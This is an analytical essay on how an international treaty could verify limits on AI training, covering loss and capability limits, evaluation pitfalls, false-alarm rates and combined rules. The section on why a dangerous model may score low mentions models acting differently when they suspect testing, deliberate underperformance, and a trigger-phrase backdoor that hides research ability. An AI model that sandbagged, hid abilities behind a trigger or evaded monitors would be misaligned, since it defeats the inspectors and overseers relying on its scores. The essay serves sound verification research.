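OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large amounts of reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering. They have almost exactly the same loss as GPT-4o, but score much higher. Every model except GPT-4o complies with one of the two limits and violates the other. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss is good evidence that a model can do a lot, but a higher loss does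 not show that it can't, so inspectors who relied on loss alone would miss violations.

Developers could also make the loss look worse on purpose. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains Kaplan's point that changes in training can raise the loss while barely reducing ability. One simple way would be to flatten the model's predictions. If a model gives the correct token an 80% probability, its loss on that token is 0.22. If the developer changes the final step so that the probability drops to 60%, the loss rises to 0.51, but the correct token is still the most likely prediction. The developer could reverse the change after the inspection. Inspectors who could examine the model's code would probably catch this change, but they might miss a subtler version built into the training.

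Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach a model unwanted behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites Anthropic's related concern that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

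Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and outsiders can't reproduce the scores in the table. Anthropic's index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, another reference note. But OpenAI's own curve supports the main point. Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more useful. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from work done after pretraining. Loss has fallen quickly again since GPT-5.3, so it may be more informative about the newest models than it was about those of 2024 and 2025.

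The disagreement is also narrower than it seems, because Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan suggests three measurements: an index of a model's ability after all training, tests of whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wants auditors inside the companies to check the figures for models that outsiders cannot use.

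### Limits on the rate of improvement

Drafters could instead limit how fast models improve. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026, would let the government require such limits. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, according to Transformer's report *The strongest AI bills yet*.

A limit of this kind works like a waiting period that is longer for bigger jumps in capability. Suppose the limit rises by 13.6 points a year on Anthropic's index, which was the company's earlier pace. A model 5.8 points above the limit would have to wait about five months. A company that improved its models more slowly than that would never have to wait.

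Whether progress has sped up depends on what the drafters measure. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an Epoch AI analysis from April 2026, found acceleration on three of its four measures. The answer can also depend on the scale. One of the measures is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon grows from one hour to two and then to four over equal periods, its growth has accelerated when measured in hours but been steady when measured in doublings. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the horizon, which corresponds to doublings. If negotiators left the scale open, each side could honestly report a different speed.

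A rate limit also sets no maximum on a model's eventual ability, so it is more useful to a government that wants time to prepare than to one that fears a particular ability. The limit depends on a reliable measure of the starting point. A company that understated its current model's ability would later appear to have broken the limit, while one that overstated it could improve more than the limit allows without appearing to break it.

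### Why a dangerous model may score low

A test can show that a model has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the tester may not have tried hard enough. The number of attempts makes a large difference. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in one attempt, its chance of solving a problem at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − 0.95^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once is 40% in ten attempts and more than 99% in a hundred. A limit of 50% would allow this model if inspectors gave it ten attempts and ban it if they gave it twenty (64%). An owner with a large data center can make many attempts at a research problem, and can often find the successful one by running the code.

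A model's capabilities also depend on the tools and instructions it is given. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted that at the start of 2026, agents with basic tools would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and agents with carefully optimized tools would score 87%. Inspectors who used only basic tools could therefore miss a model that performs well above the limit with its owner's better tools.

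Outside testers often have less access than the developer. A model may refuse a task it could do, and testers who can't switch off its safety training may mistake the refusal for inability. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from 2024, argued that outsiders with such limited access might miss dangerous abilities that users, with more time and better techniques, would later draw out. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let some outside groups turn its safety filters down or off, and treaty inspectors would need at least that much access.

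A model can also gain abilities after an accurate test if its owner trains it further, gives it better tools or has many copies work together. Sanders and Casar try to cover this with the words "can easily be modified", but inspectors would then need to agree on what counts as easy. Drafters could allow for later gains by setting the limit lower. Suppose they want no model ever to exceed 150 on Anthropic's index, and leave a margin of 22 points, the gap between GPT-4o and o3. They would have to ban every model above 128, and GPT-4o, at 127, would only just be legal. The margin would reduce missed violations but cause more false alarms, because many harmless products would be banned.

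Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to monitor and often consider whether they are being evaluated. That alone does not prove that a model has deliberately underperformed, and much of the concern is that models behave better in tests than in ordinary use. But if a model held back on research tasks, its score would understate its ability, and inspectors would miss a violation.

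Under a treaty, the developer too has a reason to hide a model's research ability. It could train the model to fail research tasks unless the instructions contained a secret phrase. Inspectors could try to undo this by briefly training a copy on good solutions, since restoring a hidden ability is much easier than teaching a new one. They could also record a hash of the tested model's parameters and later compare it with a hash of the model in use. Neither step would help with a second model that the developer never declared.

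### Why a harmless model may score high

Inspectors would raise false alarms if they tested for something easier than the capability they feared. A model may solve most day-long tasks with clear answers and still be unable to choose a promising research problem, notice that an experiment makes no sense, or work usefully for a month. Banning it would take a good programming tool off the market without preventing automated research. Leaked tasks can also cause false alarms, because a model trained on solutions from the web can repeat them without being able to solve new problems.

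A capability limit based on an old test can prove too strict or too loose. Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge published in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so it is practically impossible to score much more than 93% honestly. A limit set at 60% in 2020 might have seemed safely distant, but it would have banned GPT-4 and nearly every model built since, while a limit of 95% would never have banned any model, however capable. Even if a test has no errors, inspectors can't use it to identify which of the leading models is dangerous when they all score 90%.

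If inspectors replace old tasks with harder ones, they have to decide which score on the new test is equivalent to the old limit. The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index does this by comparing models scored on both tests. This works only if there are enough such models, which would be a reason for a treaty to keep a few permitted models as a fixed reference.

### Forecasts and tests during training

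A size limit lets inspectors object on the first day of a run, when there is no model to test. Forecasts can give inspectors enforcing a capability rule some of the same early warning. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) tries to predict how well the model trained with the most computation in a series will do at mathematics and coding, using results from models trained with less. It compares three predictors: the computation used, the model's size together with its amount of data, and the probability that the models trained with less computation assign to correct solutions. The last could be especially useful to inspectors, because a model that never solves a problem scores zero even though the probability it assigns to the correct solution may already be rising from one in a trillion to one in a million. Inspectors could use that rise to anticipate the ability before it shows up in test scores.

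Forecasts based on past trends can be reasonably good. In February 2025, Apollo Research predicted that the best agents would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 80.9% by then. But that forecast was for the best model in the industry, and a six-point error for a single model could put it on the wrong side of a limit. Some abilities also improve in jumps that no trend predicts. A forecast alone is therefore a poor reason to ban a run, though inspectors can use it to decide which runs to watch closely.

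They could then test copies of the half-trained model, more often as its predicted score approached the limit. The model would do badly at research tasks without post-training, so the company, or the inspectors using its equipment, would first briefly post-train each copy. Fine-tuning takes so little compute that the 2,600 chips in the example run could do this in about a day. The tests would reveal much of what the model could already do, but not what months of reinforcement learning might add. Companies would need to repeat the tests during that later stage, when research ability may rise fastest.

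Each test needs both the model, which the company wants to keep secret, and the tasks, which the inspectors want to keep secret. An isolated system that both sides trust, like the one Cankaya proposes for checking computations, could run the test and release only the score. If a copy exceeded the limit, the forbidden model would already exist, so the inspectors would also have to confirm that the system had erased the copy and that the main run had stopped.

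## What each rule catches, and how rules can be combined

Rules on purpose, activity, scale and capability fail on different training runs, so drafters may be able to make up for one rule's failures by adding another.

### Four rules applied to five runs

Suppose a treaty is meant to prevent automated AI research, and inspectors apply each of the four sample rules to five training runs:

- A company trains a coding model for its customers with 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A year later it also puts 3,000 copies to work on its own AI research.
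- A weather service uses just as many operations to train a model on weather records alone.
- A start-up trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, with 2.7 × 10²³ operations. It has no plans for research, but then finds that the model is good at it and runs 3,000 copies.
- A laboratory announces that it is training a model to automate its research, uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and does what it announced.
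- Another company trains what it calls a coding assistant with 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Its executives have secretly decided to use the model for research, and later do.

The scale limit is 10²⁴ operations, the activity limit is 1,000 agents, and the capability limit is completing half of the 100 day-long research tasks. Inspectors are right to flag a run if and only if its model ends up automating AI research.

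| Run | Purpose rule | Activity rule | Scale rule | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model, later used for research | Miss | Caught when the agents start | Caught | Caught when inspectors test the model |
| Weather model | Cleared | Cleared | False alarm | Cleared |
| Small model, good at research | Miss | Caught if inspectors know about the chips | Miss | Caught if inspectors know about the model |
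| Openly declared research automation | Caught at once | Caught when the agents start | Caught | Caught if the training succeeds |
| Secret research plan | Miss, unless somebody talks | Caught when the agents start | Caught | Caught, unless the owner hides the ability |

The purpose rule misses the first company's model and the start-up's because nobody intended to automate research when training them. It misses the secret plan because the run looks exactly like an honest one. It catches only the laboratory that announced its purpose, and no laboratory would do so once the treaty was in force. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements that are solely about intent from their study. They think declarations of intent can help to build norms but "are not verifiable claims".

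The commercial run and the secret one involve the same computation and lead to the same use. The other three rules treat the two alike, which is right if the aim is to prevent that use.

The scale rule wrongly flags the weather model because it doesn't measure what the model learned. It misses the start-up's model because most of the computation went into the stronger model it was trained on.

The activity rule gives the right verdict on all five runs, but only after a capable model exists, and by then the owner may have copied it to chips that inspectors don't know about. It could also raise false alarms over agents whose work is hard to classify, such as 3,000 agents making a model cheaper to serve.

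The capability rule does nearly as well and produces a result earlier. The models it misses are those that inspectors never get to test or whose ability the tests understate.

Only one of the five runs is harmless, so the comparison makes the scale and capability rules look better than they are. If the first company had no researchers and only sold its model, both rules would still flag it. Some governments would not call this a false alarm, because the company could hire researchers and move its copies to research in an afternoon. Drafters therefore have to decide whether the treaty should prevent automated AI research or the existence of models that could do it.

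### Why most alarms would be false

In practice, harmless runs would far outnumber forbidden ones. Suppose the parties declare 200 training runs a year and two of them are violations. The inspectors' method detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of compliant runs:

true alarms: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

false alarms: 198 × 0.10 = 19.8

share of alarms that are real: 1.8 / (1.8 + 19.8) = 1/12

Inspectors would raise about 22 alarms a year, 20 of them against developers who had followed the rules. They would also miss one violation every five years on average.

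Detecting every violation would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 48%.

Instruments that measure something physical can reach such rates. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the electric current going into a chip. The researchers hid 188 bursts of training inside declared inference, some only five seconds long. The monitor detected all of them, usually within about three seconds. Single readings were wrong 0.6% of the time during honest inference and 0.1% when the chip was idle. The monitor doesn't raise an alarm over a single reading, and it raised none during honest inference on the test day.

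These error rates apply to short readings, so they can't simply replace the 10% in the calculation, which applies to a whole run. They also depend on how strict the test is. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* sets the false alarm rate at 1%, and a stricter setting would cause more misses. The paper uses simulations to find the setting that gives this rate, but a real inspector would need power records from data centers known to be free of training, or some substitute for them.

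The current monitor also has an easier task than a treaty might require, because it only has to detect whether a chip is training a model. Judgements about a model's research ability or its owner's plans could well be wrong 10% of the time or more.

### What should follow an alarm

How much the 20 false alarms matter depends on what happens next. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, B the benefit of stopping a violation, and H the harm of taking the same action against a compliant developer. The action is worth taking if

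p × B > (1 − p) × H

When p is 1/12, B must be more than 11 times H. Asking a question easily passes this test because it takes a compliant company a few days of staff time, so inspectors can question all 22 developers.

A closer inspection does more harm, because inspectors may see secrets unrelated to the treaty. It can still be worthwhile, since it removes most of the false alarms. Suppose a second inspection is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent. Then 1.62 of the 1.8 real alarms would remain, along with 1.98 of the 19.8 false ones. The share of alarms that are real would rise from 8% to 45%, and to 88% after a third such inspection. However, more violators would be missed, because a violator would be caught only by failing all three inspections, and 27% would pass at least one.

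Arms control researchers plan for this kind of follow-up. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) proposes spacecraft that would use a beam to check satellites for nuclear warheads, with a 90% chance of detecting a single warhead. If a satellite set off a false alarm, another craft would approach to within 0.55 kilometres, or use a higher dose from 0.7 kilometres, and establish unambiguously that there was no warhead on board. This works because a warhead is a physical object. In AI, a closer look can settle how many operations a run used but may not settle its purpose, because the second team of inspectors would study the same ambiguous data as the first and probably make the same mistakes.

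Sabotage does the most harm. A government that attacked after every first alarm would hit about 20 harmless projects a year to stop fewer than two forbidden ones. Even if it waited for three independent inspections, it would attack a compliant developer about once every five years. The attack might kill people or start a war, and nobody could undo it after finding the mistake. But each government sets its own value for B. One that expects a rival's AI to dominate it forever may think B is thousands of times H, and attack on the first alarm.

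Daley recommends consequences more severe than a question but less severe than an attack, such as stricter inspections or the suspension of mutual market access. A government can reverse both if it acted by mistake. It would have to agree with its rival in advance on these consequences and on what counts as a serious breach.

### Building a combined rule

Inspectors can combine two independent checks, each with the error rates above, in two simple ways. If they raise an alarm when either check finds something, they detect 99% of violations but wrongly flag 19% of compliant runs. If they raise it only when both do, they detect 81% and wrongly flag 1%. Drafters can get some of the advantages of both by attaching mild consequences to a sensitive first check and stricter ones only to further checks.

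A combined rule might read as follows:

1. *A developer shall declare any training run above 10²³ operations before it starts.*
2. *Inspectors shall test the finished model. A model below the lower mark is unrestricted. A model between the two marks may serve customers and is subject to paragraph 3. Nobody may use a model above the upper mark until the parties agree on safeguards.*
3. *The owner of a model between the marks shall log all its computing and spend at most 20% of it on improving AI models.*
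4. *Evidence of purpose may justify an exemption, or settle a case that the tests and logs leave open.*

Others have proposed parts of this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require strict oversight of training above a set amount of computation. Auditors would examine the model, the company's information security and its management. A network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if they judged the risk unacceptable. *Article VIII*, part of a draft treaty, sorts research much as paragraph 2 sorts models. An international agency would classify restricted research as either banned or controlled, and states would have to monitor controlled research.

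The size limit for declarations can be low because a false alarm causes little trouble. The weather service fills in a form, inspectors confirm that the data contains only weather records, and the service can go ahead. A low limit also makes the start-up declare its small model, which the 10²⁴ limit would have missed.

The ability test determines which restrictions apply to a model, not just whether it is legal. A company can keep selling a coding model that scores between the lower and upper marks. A wrong score near the lower mark leads to unnecessary record-keeping for a harmless model or too little supervision for a capable one, but it doesn't take a good product off the market. A mistake at the upper mark is much more serious, so inspectors should repeat tests with scores near it.

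**Activity.** *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the kind of log that paragraph 3 needs. The company would record the chip type, time and user for every job. For research jobs, it would also record the code, the data and any agents the job started. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into work that improves models and work that doesn't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as harmless, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, a company spends 66% of its computing on improving models before the limit and 20% afterwards, and most of the freed computing goes to serving customers.

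Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary between the two kinds of work has many edge cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, count doubtful work as improving models because they prefer false alarms to misses. Here a false alarm only uses up some of the company's 20%, which is far milder than an accusation of cheating.

The allowance also has to be larger than the auditors' margin of error. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead them. If that means 6% of all computing, a company with a 20% allowance might secretly reach 26%. With a 5% allowance, it could more than double its research without being caught.

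Inspectors consider purpose last, and only in a few cases. A hospital group might ask to train a model above the upper mark for drug research, and offer its contracts, its data and permanent monitoring to support its request. Or an alarm might remain unresolved after a closer inspection. If the odds of a violation were 1 to 11, a leaked memo that is 171 times as likely to appear in a forbidden project as in a permitted one would raise the chance of a violation from 8% to 94%. Such evidence is rare, so the other steps have to work without it.

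This rule treats the company with the secret plan the same as the laboratory that announced its purpose. Both declare their runs, both models probably score between the marks, and both owners can spend 20% of their computing on improving models. The company gains nothing from secrecy as long as its chips are in the accounts, and honesty no longer puts the laboratory at a disadvantage. However, 20% of a large company's computing can still run thousands of research agents, so the allowance slows automated AI research, but only the upper mark could stop it.

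### Who has to prove what

Doubt will remain at every step, and whoever bears the burden of proof will suffer from it. Doubt leads to false alarms if the developer has to prove compliance, and to missed violations if the accuser has to prove a violation.

| Step | Who has to show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The developer declares its runs. A state that suspects an undeclared run has to identify a site or missing chips | Inspectors ask for an explanation |
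| Ability | The developer gives inspectors full access and shows that the model is below a mark | The model goes into the stricter group |
| Activity | The owner accounts for all its computing | Unexplained chip-hours count toward the 20% |
| Purpose | The owner proves it to get an exemption, or the accuser proves it to establish a violation | No exemption and no finding of violation |

Developers bear most of the burden of proof in the middle steps because they have the evidence. But Harack and colleagues point out that negative claims are much harder to prove than positive ones. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it has no equally simple way to show that it lacks one. No general model would pass if its developer had to prove that no possible tool or prompt could make it more capable, so a developer should be able to meet this burden by cooperating fully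 with an agreed set of tests.

Computing is easier to account for because there is a finite amount of it. The more of it the owner accounts for, the less can have gone into forbidden work. This doesn't help with chips inspectors don't know about, so the other state has to be responsible for finding undeclared data centers.

Under a rule based on purpose, a company that wants special treatment has to justify it, and a government that accuses a company of secret intentions needs evidence, not just suspicion. The presumption of a forbidden aim in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would spare inspectors from having to prove intent, but it treats a careless company like a hostile one.

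### What a combined rule would still miss

A violator needs to get past only one of these steps. Baker and colleagues reason that a verification system is therefore about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part. If inspectors detect 90% of violations at declared sites but only 30% at undeclared sites, a rational violator will build an undeclared site, so the true detection rate is close to 30%. This estimate assumes that hiding a site costs no more than cheating at a declared one, and it leaves out violators who spread small violations over several parts of the system.

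*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) applies a similar argument to nearly every plan for slowing AI. A company can do whatever the plan restricts on computers that nobody monitors. It could also buy access to another company's model, as any customer would, and use that model for its research. Its own logs would record little computing, and the supplier's logs would record an ordinary sale. To prevent this, auditors would have to match the records of several companies, perhaps in several countries.

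The start-up's example shows how the rule could fail over time. Its model is above the limit for declarations today, but if the computation needed for such a model falls tenfold a year, a similar one will be well below the limit next year. Inspectors would then learn about it only if it ran on monitored chips.

Reports can also come too late. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for American regulation from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have companies report every quarter on how far they have automated AI research and how well people oversee it, and report any important change within four business days. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose so quickly in 2026 that a quarterly report alone could miss much of such a change for weeks. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic voluntarily covers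 many of the same topics, including how it divides its computing and how well it oversees its agents. A rival government could use such figures if auditors it trusted had checked them.

### Daley's warning about better monitoring

Each step of the combined rule requires the developer to disclose more. Daley's own example stops after the declaration. Daley calls this arrangement a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, but doubts it would be easy to agree on even this much monitoring.

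Daley starts from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because detecting violations trades off against protecting secrets. A monitor may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are to confirm that a training run stayed below a limit. The same facts reveal how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power and what its bottlenecks are. A series of brief reports can show how often a laboratory starts a new experiment. The other side can also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

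Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the treaty in the other country cite that doubt and demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI tools can detect more violations from the same data, but they can also extract more secrets from it, so they may make an agreement harder to reach.

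The 1963 dispute over three or seven inspections a year shows that such a demand may have little to do with measurement. Suppose seismographs had left 50 unexplained tremors in a year, one of which was a secret bomb test. Inspectors who chose tremors at random would have found the test 6% of the time with three visits and 14% of the time with seven. Good intelligence would have improved the odds in both cases, but neither number of visits came close to guaranteeing detection, so the choice between them was political. Each extra visit let the inspected country offer more reassurance but also gave it more reason to fear spying.

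Negotiators on AI could have the same argument. With the 22 alarms a year in the example above, any given alarm would have a 14% chance of a closer inspection if three were allowed each year, and a 32% chance if seven were. A government can't calculate which number is enough. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a government should be if a perfect system covered 80% of a rival's chips, and answer that it depends on why the government wanted the agreement. They also note that the American secretary of state George Shultz, defending the 1987 missile treaty, told senators there was no such thing as "absolute, 100 percent verification".

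Opponents can use real technical doubts to defeat a treaty. In the test ban debate, they argued that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was possible, but the risk depended on the local rock, the digging and how much else a cheater would have to hide. Opponents assumed the best conditions for cheating, and supporters stressed how difficult cheating would be. An AI treaty would face similar claims about training spread over hundreds of small sites.

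Some critics think no amount of monitoring is enough. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while American courts would make American companies obey. The claim about China's intentions is a prediction, supported mainly by comparisons with Germany after 1919 and the Soviet Union. But the difference between the legal systems matters for a combined rule. Chip counts and power meters work the same way in both countries, whereas evidence of purpose comes from courts, journalists and whistleblowers, who would probably expose an American violation sooner than a Chinese one. This is another reason to give evidence of purpose a small role.

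Daley proposes that monitoring devices separate the answer about compliance from everything else they record, and that the inspected country be able to check what information left the building. Nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state. Daley also proposes that experts from both sides test the methods together before negotiating positions become fixed, and publish what remains uncertain without explaining how to cheat. Scientists did this for the later ban on all nuclear tests, but it took them two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

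### Martin and Kelly's case for restraint

Daley assumes, without arguing for it, that both countries want some restraint. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that both should want it, because mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that governments can constrain the process of developing and deploying such AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report on and audit.

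A process-based approach resembles the first three steps of the combined rule. Auditors can check whether a company declared a run, tested the model and kept its logs without knowing what its executives wanted. Martin and Kelly are more optimistic than Daley, who thinks the auditing itself may drive the two countries apart.

Whether restraint is rational depends partly on how quickly audits detect cheating. Suppose each country gains 3 points a month if both hold back and 1 point if both race. A country that races secretly while the other holds back gains 5. If its rival discovers the cheating after one month and starts racing too, the cheater is 2 points ahead of where mutual restraint would have left it, and one month of open racing cancels that gain. If discovery takes a year, the cheater is 24 points ahead, and canceling that gain takes another year of open racing.

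This is the usual reasoning about repeated games, which Harack and colleagues also apply to AI agreements. It favours restraint only if the game continues. A country that could turn a year's secret lead into permanent dominance would never be punished for cheating. Inspectors would have to find the violation well before then, and the other government would need a response that still worked. Daley likewise argues that if inspectors discover a forbidden model after its owner has finished and copied it, the discovery provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.
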